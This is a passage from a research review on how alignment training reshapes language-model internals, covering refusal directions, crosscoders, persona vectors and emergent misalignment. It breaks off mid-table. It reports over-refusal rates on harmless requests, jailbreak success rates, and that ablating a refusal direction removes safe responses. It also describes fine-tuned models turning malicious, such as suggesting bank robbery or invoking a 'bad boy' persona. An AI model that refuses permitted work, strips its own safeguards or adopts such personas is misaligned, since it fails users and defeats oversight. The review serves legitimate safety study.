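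They asked how easily a linear probe could tell a preferred answer from a rejected one. For each pair, they took the hidden state at the last token of each answer and subtracted one from the other:

Δ = state for the chosen answer − state for the rejected answer

The probe had to label Δ as 1 and −Δ as 0. Subtraction cancels what the two states share, such as the topic, but not differences in length or style, so the probe may rely partly on those. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer of each model.

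| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| PPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| SimPO | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| DPO | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| ORPO | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.912 |
| GRPO | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| KTO | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.988 |

KTO and GRPO made the two kinds of answer easier to separate in all three models. PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. Sinha and colleagues used a crosscoder to study these declines, and attribute the one under DPO to rotated features and the one under ORPO to weakened features.

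These differences are clear, but it is much less clear that the methods caused them. Sinha and colleagues call their starting models "base", but these are public instruction-tuned models. The experiment therefore measures the effect of further preference training on an already aligned model. This training was also light. It applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, so the MLP weights, which matter most in the toxicity studies, could not change.

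The training settings also differed between methods. ORPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability that another language model grades out of ten, ORPO lowered Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. Because the training damaged the models this badly, these results are weak evidence of what ORPO does when it works. The probe scored 0.860 on the damaged Llama model, so the model's hidden states still distinguished good answers from bad ones even though it could no longer give good answers.

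KTO, in contrast, produced by far the largest gains in separability, but MT-Bench scores fell slightly in all three models. Sinha and colleagues attribute the gains to KTO's heavier penalty for undesirable answers, but the settings they list weight desirable and undesirable answers equally.

The data may explain the gains for KTO and GRPO instead. Sinha and colleagues drew each method's probe examples from that method's version of UltraFeedback. KTO uses a separate version with single-answer labels, so its probe may have had an easier task. This objection is weaker for GRPO, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and its score did not change. GRPO's gain is therefore better supported than KTO's.

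### Refusal after three kinds of training

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, avoided two of these problems by starting from true base models and training all their weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three safety methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that contain reasoning about whether a request is safe before the decision, and ORPO.

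The table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak test set that succeeded, and the percentage of requests the model refused from XSTest, a set of safe requests written to look unsafe.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
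| Gemma-2-9B | Jailbreaks that succeeded | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmless requests refused | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreaks that succeeded | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless requests refused | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the strongest protection against jailbreaks in every model and refused fewer harmless requests than ordinary SFT. However, the methods were trained on different data, so the comparison is less controlled than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. Both SFT versions used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO requires a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, built by matching the safety prompts to a larger safety collection. If that set contained no ordinary prompts, as the description implies, the difference in data could explain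 much of ORPO's advantage.

Each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's, as Du and colleagues had found in released model pairs, and from those produced by the other methods. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. In Llama and Qwen, the strength of the direction, measured as the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, peaked between layers 22 and 30 after SFT and ORPO but rose gradually through the network after reasoning-based training.

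Nguyen and colleagues infer that reasoning-based training gives a model a distinct refusal mechanism, but timing might also explain their results. A model trained to reason first writes several sentences before it refuses or complies, so its hidden states at the end of the prompt may not yet determine which it will do. If so, its refusal direction at that point would be weaker than in the other models, and different, even if it later used the same mechanism to refuse. Reading the hidden states at the end of the reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

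The researchers also claim a trade-off between three goals, which they call an alignment trilemma. The goals are refusal spread over many components, safety that can be increased without loss of general ability, and behaviour that small local edits can correct. None of the three training methods achieved all of these.

The evidence on general ability comes from steering. Adding the refusal direction to Llama's hidden states lowered its accuracy on 200 exam questions from 28–36 per cent to 0–4 per cent across all three training methods. Gemma's accuracy stayed roughly constant under all three. The effect of steering on accuracy therefore depended on the model and hardly at all on the training method. Llama may simply have refused the exam questions when steered towards refusal.

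Steering single attention heads did not usefully improve safety in Llama or Gemma, and Nguyen and colleagues considered Qwen's heads too unimportant to try steering. In a trade-off, gaining one property worsens another, and the experiments can't show this for a property that no method achieved. They support the weaker conclusion that none of these nine trained models was satisfactory on every count.

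### Where in the network the change sits

If alignment training changed only a few layers, researchers would know where to place a probe, and attackers would know what to remove. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for such layers in Llama-3.2-1B by patching hidden states from the Instruct version into the base model, one layer at a time. For 80 pairs of chosen and rejected answers, Chaudhury measured how each patch changed

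log P(chosen answer) − log P(rejected answer)

Patching in states from the middle of the network had the largest effect, especially those from layer 8 of 16. At a neighbouring layer, keeping only the four main directions of variation in the patched states gave nearly the full effect. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is located in a narrow set of middle layers and a few directions.

This experiment can't establish where training made its changes, because a state taken from the Instruct model at layer 8 also contains the effects of every earlier layer. The small effect of late layers is also puzzling. If a patch replaces the final layer's states at every position, the base model should produce almost exactly the Instruct model's probabilities. A larger effect from a middle layer would then exceed the real difference between the two models, which would suggest that mixing their states had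 created an effect found in neither. The study also covers only one pair of small models and describes the tuned model inconsistently, as a product of SFT in the text and of DPO in a figure. Its results are at most a reason to look at middle layers in other models.

Moving weights between models is a more direct test than moving hidden states. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of a safety-trained model into its less safe counterpart and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. One pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the reasoning model it was trained from, and the other was a safety-tuned Llama and Llama-3.1-8B. They kept only prompts that the safe model refused and the other answered, so after a perfect transfer the hybrid would refuse every prompt.

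In the larger test, on the RealSafe pair, copying all MLP weights produced 61 refusals out of 100, and copying all attention weights produced 8. The smaller tests on both pairs gave the same ranking. Part of the gap may be due to the MLP layers in these models having several times as many weights as the attention layers. Still, the result is consistent with the DPO studies, in which MLP layers also played the main role. It also suggests that Sinha and colleagues' attention-only training may be a poor guide to what full training does.

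Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that brought the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, which they take as evidence that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network. However, this block on its own never led the next best by more than one prompt out of 30, and in two searches it did not lead at all, so a secondary criterion decided the choice. In the larger test it produced 13 refusals out of 100, against 11 for layers 20 to 23. The block's selection in all six searches suggests that it matters somewhat more than the others, but most of the effect comes from outside it.

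No single region contains the refusal mechanism, and a block's contribution depends on which others are present. In the larger test, refusals rose from 13 with one block copied to 64 with six, then fell to 61 when the seventh and last was added. Copying both the attention and MLP weights of each half of the network separately gave 24 and 44 refusals. Copying more blocks also made the hybrid refuse more harmless requests. With all MLP weights copied, it refused 33 of 100.

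Nguyen and colleagues patched hidden states within each trained model and found the largest effects in late layers. Training could still have changed weights in the middle layers, since a change at layer 10 affects the hidden states at every later layer. For the same reason, a probe may work best at a layer whose weights changed little.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured how far hidden states moved during training. Chopra fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: logical inference, arithmetic, tool use and refusing harmful requests. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. After the refusal training, hidden states at layer 22 of 26 had an average cosine similarity of 0.980 with their originals. When Chopra passed both sets of states through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model,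 the resulting feature activations had a similarity of only 0.707. For logical inference, the two figures were 0.960 and 0.557.

A cosine of 0.980 corresponds to a sideways movement of about a fifth of the vector's length, which is enough to matter. The lower figure may exaggerate the change, because features in this autoencoder are active only above a threshold, so small movements can switch them on or off. One can't tell how much of the drop reflects a change in meaning without knowing how much a random movement of the same size would lower the figure.

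The similarity figures don't support Chopra's claim that safety training affects early layers more than the other tasks do. At layer 7, feature similarity was 0.898 after safety training, about the same as after arithmetic training and higher than after logical inference training. In all four tasks, the largest change was at layer 22. Chopra bases the claim on a count of unusual directions of change, but safety training produced only three at layer 7 and one at layer 22, too few to establish a pattern.

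### Dependence on the model family

Some findings held in every model tested. MLP weights transferred more refusal than attention weights in both of Zong and colleagues' model pairs, and reasoning-based training produced the most distinctive refusal direction in all three of Nguyen and colleagues' models. Other findings varied by model. In SmolLM3, DPO and ORPO did not lower the preference probe's score, and ORPO did not seriously impair the model's ability to converse.

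The components behind refusal varied even more between models, so findings from one model would be a poor guide to the other two. Nguyen and colleagues found that the strongest component in Llama after ordinary SFT was a single attention head that suppressed refusal. In Gemma, the components they tested had roughly equal effects after the same training. In Qwen, the MLP layers dominated under all three methods.

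Architecture may not explain such differences, because model families also differ in many other ways. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Gemma-2-9B, unlike the other two models, learned from a larger model during pretraining, and suggest that this may have kept its refusal directions more alike across methods. The models that Sinha and colleagues started from had each received different post-training from their developers. Three models per study are too few to separate these causes.

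Chance may also explain some of the apparent differences between model families. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components was unstable, with rank correlations of only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. Between two runs under matched conditions, an unchanged Gemma model switched from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. Training the same model again with a different random seed could produce larger differences. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times for each model and method to distinguish effects of the model family from noise.

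## Comparing models feature by feature

Most of the comparisons so far tested a property researchers had picked in advance, such as toxicity or refusal, and would miss a change that nobody thought to look for. To search more widely, researchers break hidden states down into thousands of features without labels. They then compare which features each model has and when those features are active, to see whether alignment training adds features or uses existing ones differently.

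### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a hidden state x as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + a constant vector

The encoder computes the activations f. It multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative values to zero. The vectors d, known as decoder vectors, are the features' directions. The dictionary has many more features than the state has numbers, but only a few should be active on any token. Training minimises

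‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of d. The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², keeps the sum close to the original state. The sparsity term charges for every active feature, and a larger λ raises the charge. For example, the state (3,3) could be 3 × (1,0) + 3 × (0,1), which costs 6λ, or 3 × (1,1), which costs about 4.2λ. Training favours the single feature.

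Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages on which it is most active.

### Do base dictionaries fit aligned models?

If alignment training created many new features, an SAE trained only on the base model should reconstruct the aligned model's states badly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this on Mistral-7B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They replaced the Instruct model's states at layer 16 with the base SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. On their scale, 100 per cent means the replacement did no damage, and 0 means it did as much damage as setting the states to zero. The base SAE scored 98.85 per cent, and an SAE trained on the Instruct model scored 99.01.

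These scores overstate how well the SAEs reconstruct the states, because the baseline for comparison sets the states to zero. Doing so raises the prediction loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores in the high nineties. Kissane and colleagues themselves call this baseline very unrealistic. On a stricter measure, the base SAE explained 60.9 per cent of the variance in the Instruct model's states, compared with 69.2 per cent for the Instruct model's own SAE.

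They also left out the tokens with unusually large states (fewer than 1 per cent), which the SAEs could not reconstruct across models. The transfer failed altogether on Gemma v1 2B. Alignment training had changed that model's weights unusually strongly, which they think explains the failure. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also reports that transfer depends on the model and on the fine-tuning.

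Later training does not necessarily worsen a dictionary's fit. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a dictionary learned from earlier versions of a Qwen3 model explained about 76 per cent of the variance in both those versions and later ones.

### Feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the transfer test on six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, at three depths in each. Its SAEs had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token. Moving from web text to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and moving from the base model to the aligned one raised it by only another 2 to 3 per cent. Most of the loss of fit therefore came from the change in text. The Qwen SAEs lost very little in either step, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations.

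A base SAE might fit well only because the hidden states barely changed, so Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the two models' states had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 per cent of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two states, so the base features captured part of what had changed. But the two models' active features only partly overlapped. The number of shared active features divided by the number active in either model was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per state, that is roughly 18 to 67 in common.

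They call this feature drift, meaning that the features stay the same but alignment training changes when they are active. The evidence is suggestive, but an error of 0.3 to 0.7 is large enough that it could include many new features that the base SAE cannot express. The low overlap is also hard to interpret because, as with Chopra's feature similarities, there is no random change to compare it with.

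In a case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, they measured how much more active each base feature was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, separately in the base and aligned models. They took the 64 features with the largest difference in each model, and only 5 were in both sets. They then combined the features in each set to approximate the aligned model's refusal direction. The combination reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction for the features picked using the aligned model, and 0.34 for those picked using the base model.

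Removing the better approximation of the refusal direction from the aligned model's states cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100 to about 10 per cent, as much as removing the true direction did. Removing the approximation built from the base model's features cut the share only to about 70 per cent. Adding the better approximation made the model refuse about half of harmless prompts, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for the other.

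Galichin and colleagues conclude that refusal comes from existing features that begin to respond to harmful instructions, and they cite similar claims about the features behind misaligned personas. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that the base model's refusal direction had little influence on refusal in most aligned models. However, a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that could be new. The small overlap of 5 features may also be partly due to the prompt format, since the aligned model's states come from the end of its chat template and the base model's from a plain line break.

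### Crosscoders

An SAE trained on the base model cannot reveal a feature that only the aligned model has. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that can, the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. Both models process the same text. From their two hidden states together, the encoder computes a single activation f for each feature. Each feature has one decoder vector for the base model, b, and another for the aligned (or chat) model, c:

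base state ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

chat state ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty of λf(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) for each feature. If a feature is useless for reconstructing the base model's states, the penalty shrinks b towards zero. Researchers therefore classify features by their relative decoder norm:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / the larger of the two norms]

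If a feature has a chat norm of 2 and a base norm of 1.8, Δ is ½ × (1 + 0.2/2) = 0.55, and the feature counts as shared. If the base norm is 0.1 instead, Δ is ½ × (1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975, and the feature counts as chat-only. The usual ranges are 0 to 0.1 for base-only, 0.4 to 0.6 for shared and 0.9 to 1 for chat-only. A base norm of 1 would give 0.75, which is outside all three. These cut-offs are conventions, and Sinha and colleagues fitted separate ones to each run in their crosscoder study of six preference methods.

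Early results cast doubt on researchers' initial view that chat-only features were concepts the model had learned in fine-tuning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a small Claude base model with its fine-tuned version. Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on apparently unrelated text. The two models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts in both models. These similarities would be surprising if the chat-only features were new concepts.

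### False chat-only features

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways that the penalty on decoder norms can make a feature look chat-only when the base model also has it.

Complete shrinkage can occur when a concept is strong in the aligned model and weak in the base model. A base vector of length 0.1 would improve the base reconstruction slightly, but it would also add 0.1λ to the penalty for each unit of activation. If the added penalty is larger than the reduction in reconstruction error, training reduces the vector to zero.

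In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. A shared feature with a norm of 2 for each model and an activation of 1 adds 4λ to the loss. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with a norm of 2 and an activation of 1, together add the same amount and reconstruct both states equally well. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues found the scaling factor that made a chat-only feature's contribution best fit the base model's states. They then did the same for the aligned model's states and divided the first factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They considered the chat-only label false if the ratio was above 0.6.

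Their remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text, about 100 per token for most of their models. Splitting a concept into two features now uses up two of these activations instead of one, so training favours a single shared feature. The table shows how many features each method assigned only to the more heavily trained model, and what share of those assignments were false.

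| Models compared | Norm penalty: features | Norm penalty: false | BatchTopK: features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

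BatchTopK also found more features that really are specific to the aligned model. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ from each Gemma crosscoder. In the BatchTopK version, 301 of them were almost absent from the base model, with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the version with the norm penalty.

Medical and reasoning training may have added features despite the two zeros in the table. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that crosscoders overlook small changes because rare features do little to reduce the overall reconstruction error. They added a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' states. They tested this version on ten models deliberately given a narrow flaw or quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word. It found features that controlled the trained behaviour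 where existing crosscoders did not, but it only matched simpler methods that use no dictionary.

### What stayed specific to the chat model

Many of the 134 remaining features in Gemma 2 2B have a clear meaning. Some respond to requests for a summary or a rewrite, to jokes, to questions about the model's own feelings, or to false information from the user. Several concern refusal but have different triggers. One was strongly active on a request for bomb-making instructions and inactive on an insult to French people, while another showed the opposite pattern.

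Minder and colleagues added these two features to the model's states while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" The harmful-request feature made the model decline on safety grounds, and the stereotype feature made it warn against stereotypes about cheese. In both cases, it then answered the question anyway.

About 40 per cent of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special tokens of the chat template, so some of them may reflect familiarity with the format more than a new concept.

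To measure how much the features matter, Minder and colleagues added selected features to the base model's states and ran the result through the aligned model's remaining layers. They then measured how much closer this brought the output to the unmodified aligned model's. Of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. The whole dictionary closed 78 per cent near the start, but only 59 per cent over full responses. The crosscoder therefore fails to capture much of what distinguishes the aligned model.

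### Reserving features for each model

The dedicated-feature crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides its dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It fixes the decoder vectors of A's features at zero for model B, and those of B's features at zero for model A. Because each model has its own encoder and decoder, the method also works on models with different architectures, even though their coordinates do not correspond.

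A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B used 5 per cent partitions for features exclusive to one model. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, and weakening it made the model answer more truthfully where it normally refused. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing copyright-related requests. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

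These discoveries are useful, but most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data with known answers, the method found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives. Results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with 5 per cent partitions, and the American exceptionalism feature in two. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the method can work poorly on a base model and its fine-tuned version, the comparison that matters most for alignment training. They set the number of exclusive features in advance, so it doesn't measure how many features training added.

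### New features or new uses

The drift study and the crosscoder study emphasized different things about the same pair of models, Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, partly because of their methods. An SAE trained on the base model can only describe changes as new uses of base features, plus an error, whereas a crosscoder can represent a new use of an old feature as a new feature. Minder and colleagues explain that if a concept has the same direction in both models but alignment training makes it active in additional contexts, even an ideal crosscoder would use a shared feature for the old contexts and a chat-only feature for the additional ones. They accept that their method cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has shifted, so their 134 chat-only features could include drift.

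In the simplest kind of drift, a chat-only feature would be an old feature in a new context, so it should point in nearly the same direction as a feature of the base model. But in one check with BatchTopK, no chat-only feature had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a shared or base-only feature. Chat-only features could still be new combinations of several old directions, which would fit the refusal result, where a partial match required 64 base features.

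The count of chat-specific features is uncertain too. BatchTopK favours shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The count also depends on the cut-off. Of the 3,176 Gemma features with the highest Δ, 301 count as chat-specific if the ratio must be below 0.2, and 979 if it must be below 0.4.

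The evidence favors reuse of existing features as the explanation for most of the change. The BatchTopK crosscoder classified 62,373 of its 73,728 features as shared, and base dictionaries fit most aligned models nearly as well as dictionaries made for them. Alignment training may also add a small number of features, especially for refusal and the chat format, but neither tool can establish that they are new. Following features through training would be a better test. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do something close to this by fine-tuning a base model's dictionary to see how each feature changes.

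## Where the assistant persona and misaligned personas come from

Alignment training seems to work mostly by reusing features, and it may reuse whole characters too. A base model has to predict the words of doctors, pirates and internet trolls, because all of them appear in its training text. An aligned model normally speaks as a single character, a helpful AI assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. If this is right, a model that turns malicious after bad training has moved towards another character it learned in pretraining.

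### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the personas of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each of 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged which answers were fully in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of those answers.

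They then did the same for the default Assistant, using answers given with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = average state of the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

A direction like this exists for any character compared with the rest, but this one also appears without the Assistant's data. Lu and colleagues found the direction along which the roles varied most, and its cosine similarity with the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the extreme of this direction, but nearer the middle of the next nine directions. The result depends somewhat on the list of roles, which included many fantastical characters.

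The axis measures distance from the default character, not harmfulness. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across 2,750 conversations that opened with a role, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn. Models at the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

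Steering along the axis changes the models' behaviour. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it came from São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical prose. In Qwen and Llama, Lu and colleagues also kept the hidden states from falling below a typical value on the axis. This cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering the models' overall performance on four ability tests.

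### Steering base models towards the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis predates alignment by extracting it from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the hidden states of the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and sampled 400 completions of each at every steering strength.

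Steering towards the Assistant made both models write more often as people in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama became less creative and curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human personas in the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. The first claim is well supported, since the axis already promotes helpful characters before alignment. The second is less certain, because an opening like "My job is to" makes a human answer likely, so the test could easily miss a link to AI that the base model already had.

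Base models learn about AI characters from their training text. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a hidden train of thought for Claude Opus 4, mentioning a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a stock example from stories about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see why post-training would have taught it.

Lu and colleagues also passed the instruct model's role-played answers through base Gemma and found nearly the same main directions of variation. This is weaker evidence than the steering because both models processed the same text. The shared directions could reflect differences in the writing, such as between a ghost's prose and a consultant's, rather than characters the base model would adopt.

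*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for individual traits within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo-3's pretraining, and most of them could still steer the finished instruct model. Post-training, mainly the DPO stage, made the traits less visible in the output but did not erase the directions. The study covered only four traits.

The Assistant also shares many features with the roles it plays. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identified sparse-autoencoder features that produce the Assistant's typical traits. These features were active in 81.8 per cent of samples on average when the model spoke as the Assistant, and in 56.6 per cent when it played someone else. The Assistant may consist of traits that many characters have, or the aligned model may keep some of the Assistant's manner in every role. Measurements on an aligned model alone can't show which explanation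 is correct.

The Assistant's character also varies somewhat by language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), persona vectors from languages with plentiful training data had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with the English vector, compared with 0.713 for languages with little training data. The vectors from languages with little data were also only about half as long.

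### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, on 20 per cent of samples for eight selected questions and 6 per cent for a wider set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

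Marks and colleagues explain this by what the code suggests about its author. A programmer who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's software is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. Writing insecure code at the user's request doesn't suggest malice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong answers about car repair suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

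Two of their experiments narrow down the cause. A version of GPT-4o with no safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of safety training can't fully explain the effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is a number and contains no malicious text to imitate, so much of the malicious behavior probably came from something the model already had. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

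### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for features that cause misalignment by comparing GPT-4o's hidden states before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, with 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active on 44 test questions, then steered the model with each one. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

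The strongest feature was one they call the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's states made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

After a model had been trained on insecure code, training it on 200 benign examples was enough to suppress the misalignment fully. One would expect this if the Assistant persona was still available and the model had only switched away from it. But repair with so few examples doesn't prove that the model has returned to its earlier state, and Nadaf points out that the test used one misaligned model and two repair data sets. Nadaf also reports that Wang and colleagues themselves thought repair with unrelated data mainly suppressed the misalignment rather than reversing it.

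In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used a better control, comparing each model trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, so changes due to the subject matter should cancel out.

In the misaligned models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active. But most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most had no apparent connection with alignment, and the size of a feature's change did not predict how strongly it could steer the model.

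The researchers chose about 30 features per model that had a suggestive meaning, and one in five of these caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. Random features from the same list almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a feature for a harmful jailbreak persona made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after bad training. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant's description of its role had the opposite effect, cutting misalignment after medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent.

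These studies are good evidence that existing features can cause misalignment and reverse it. They used feature dictionaries made before the bad training, so they can't rule out that this training also creates new features. Vetter and colleagues suggest using crosscoders to look for new features.

### A persona subspace chosen in advance

Nadaf instead chose, before any misaligned training, which subspace of the hidden state to test. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. To find one for personas, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer a question under a neutral system prompt, then passed the finished answer through the model twice more, once with a system prompt that described the answer's author as reckless and harmful, and once with a prompt that described the author as careful and helpful. The words of the answer were identical both times, so the difference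 between the two sets of hidden states reflected what the model had been told about the author.

Nadaf collected such differences separately for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions in each field. To compare two fields, Nadaf calculated

overlap = average of cos² θ over the four angles θ between the subspaces

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.513 across the fields, 657 times the 0.00078 expected from random subspaces in 5,120 dimensions.

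The factor of 657 overstates the result because random directions are a weak baseline. Subspaces built in the same way for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, and those for topic reached 0.455. More usefully, the persona directions shared by the four fields overlapped by only 0.182 with the shared style directions, so most of what they contain is not style.

Nadaf saved the subspace and then trained copies of the model on bad advice. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers when Nadaf intervened on that subspace or, for comparison, on a random one.

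| Intervention | No intervention | Persona subspace | Random subspace |
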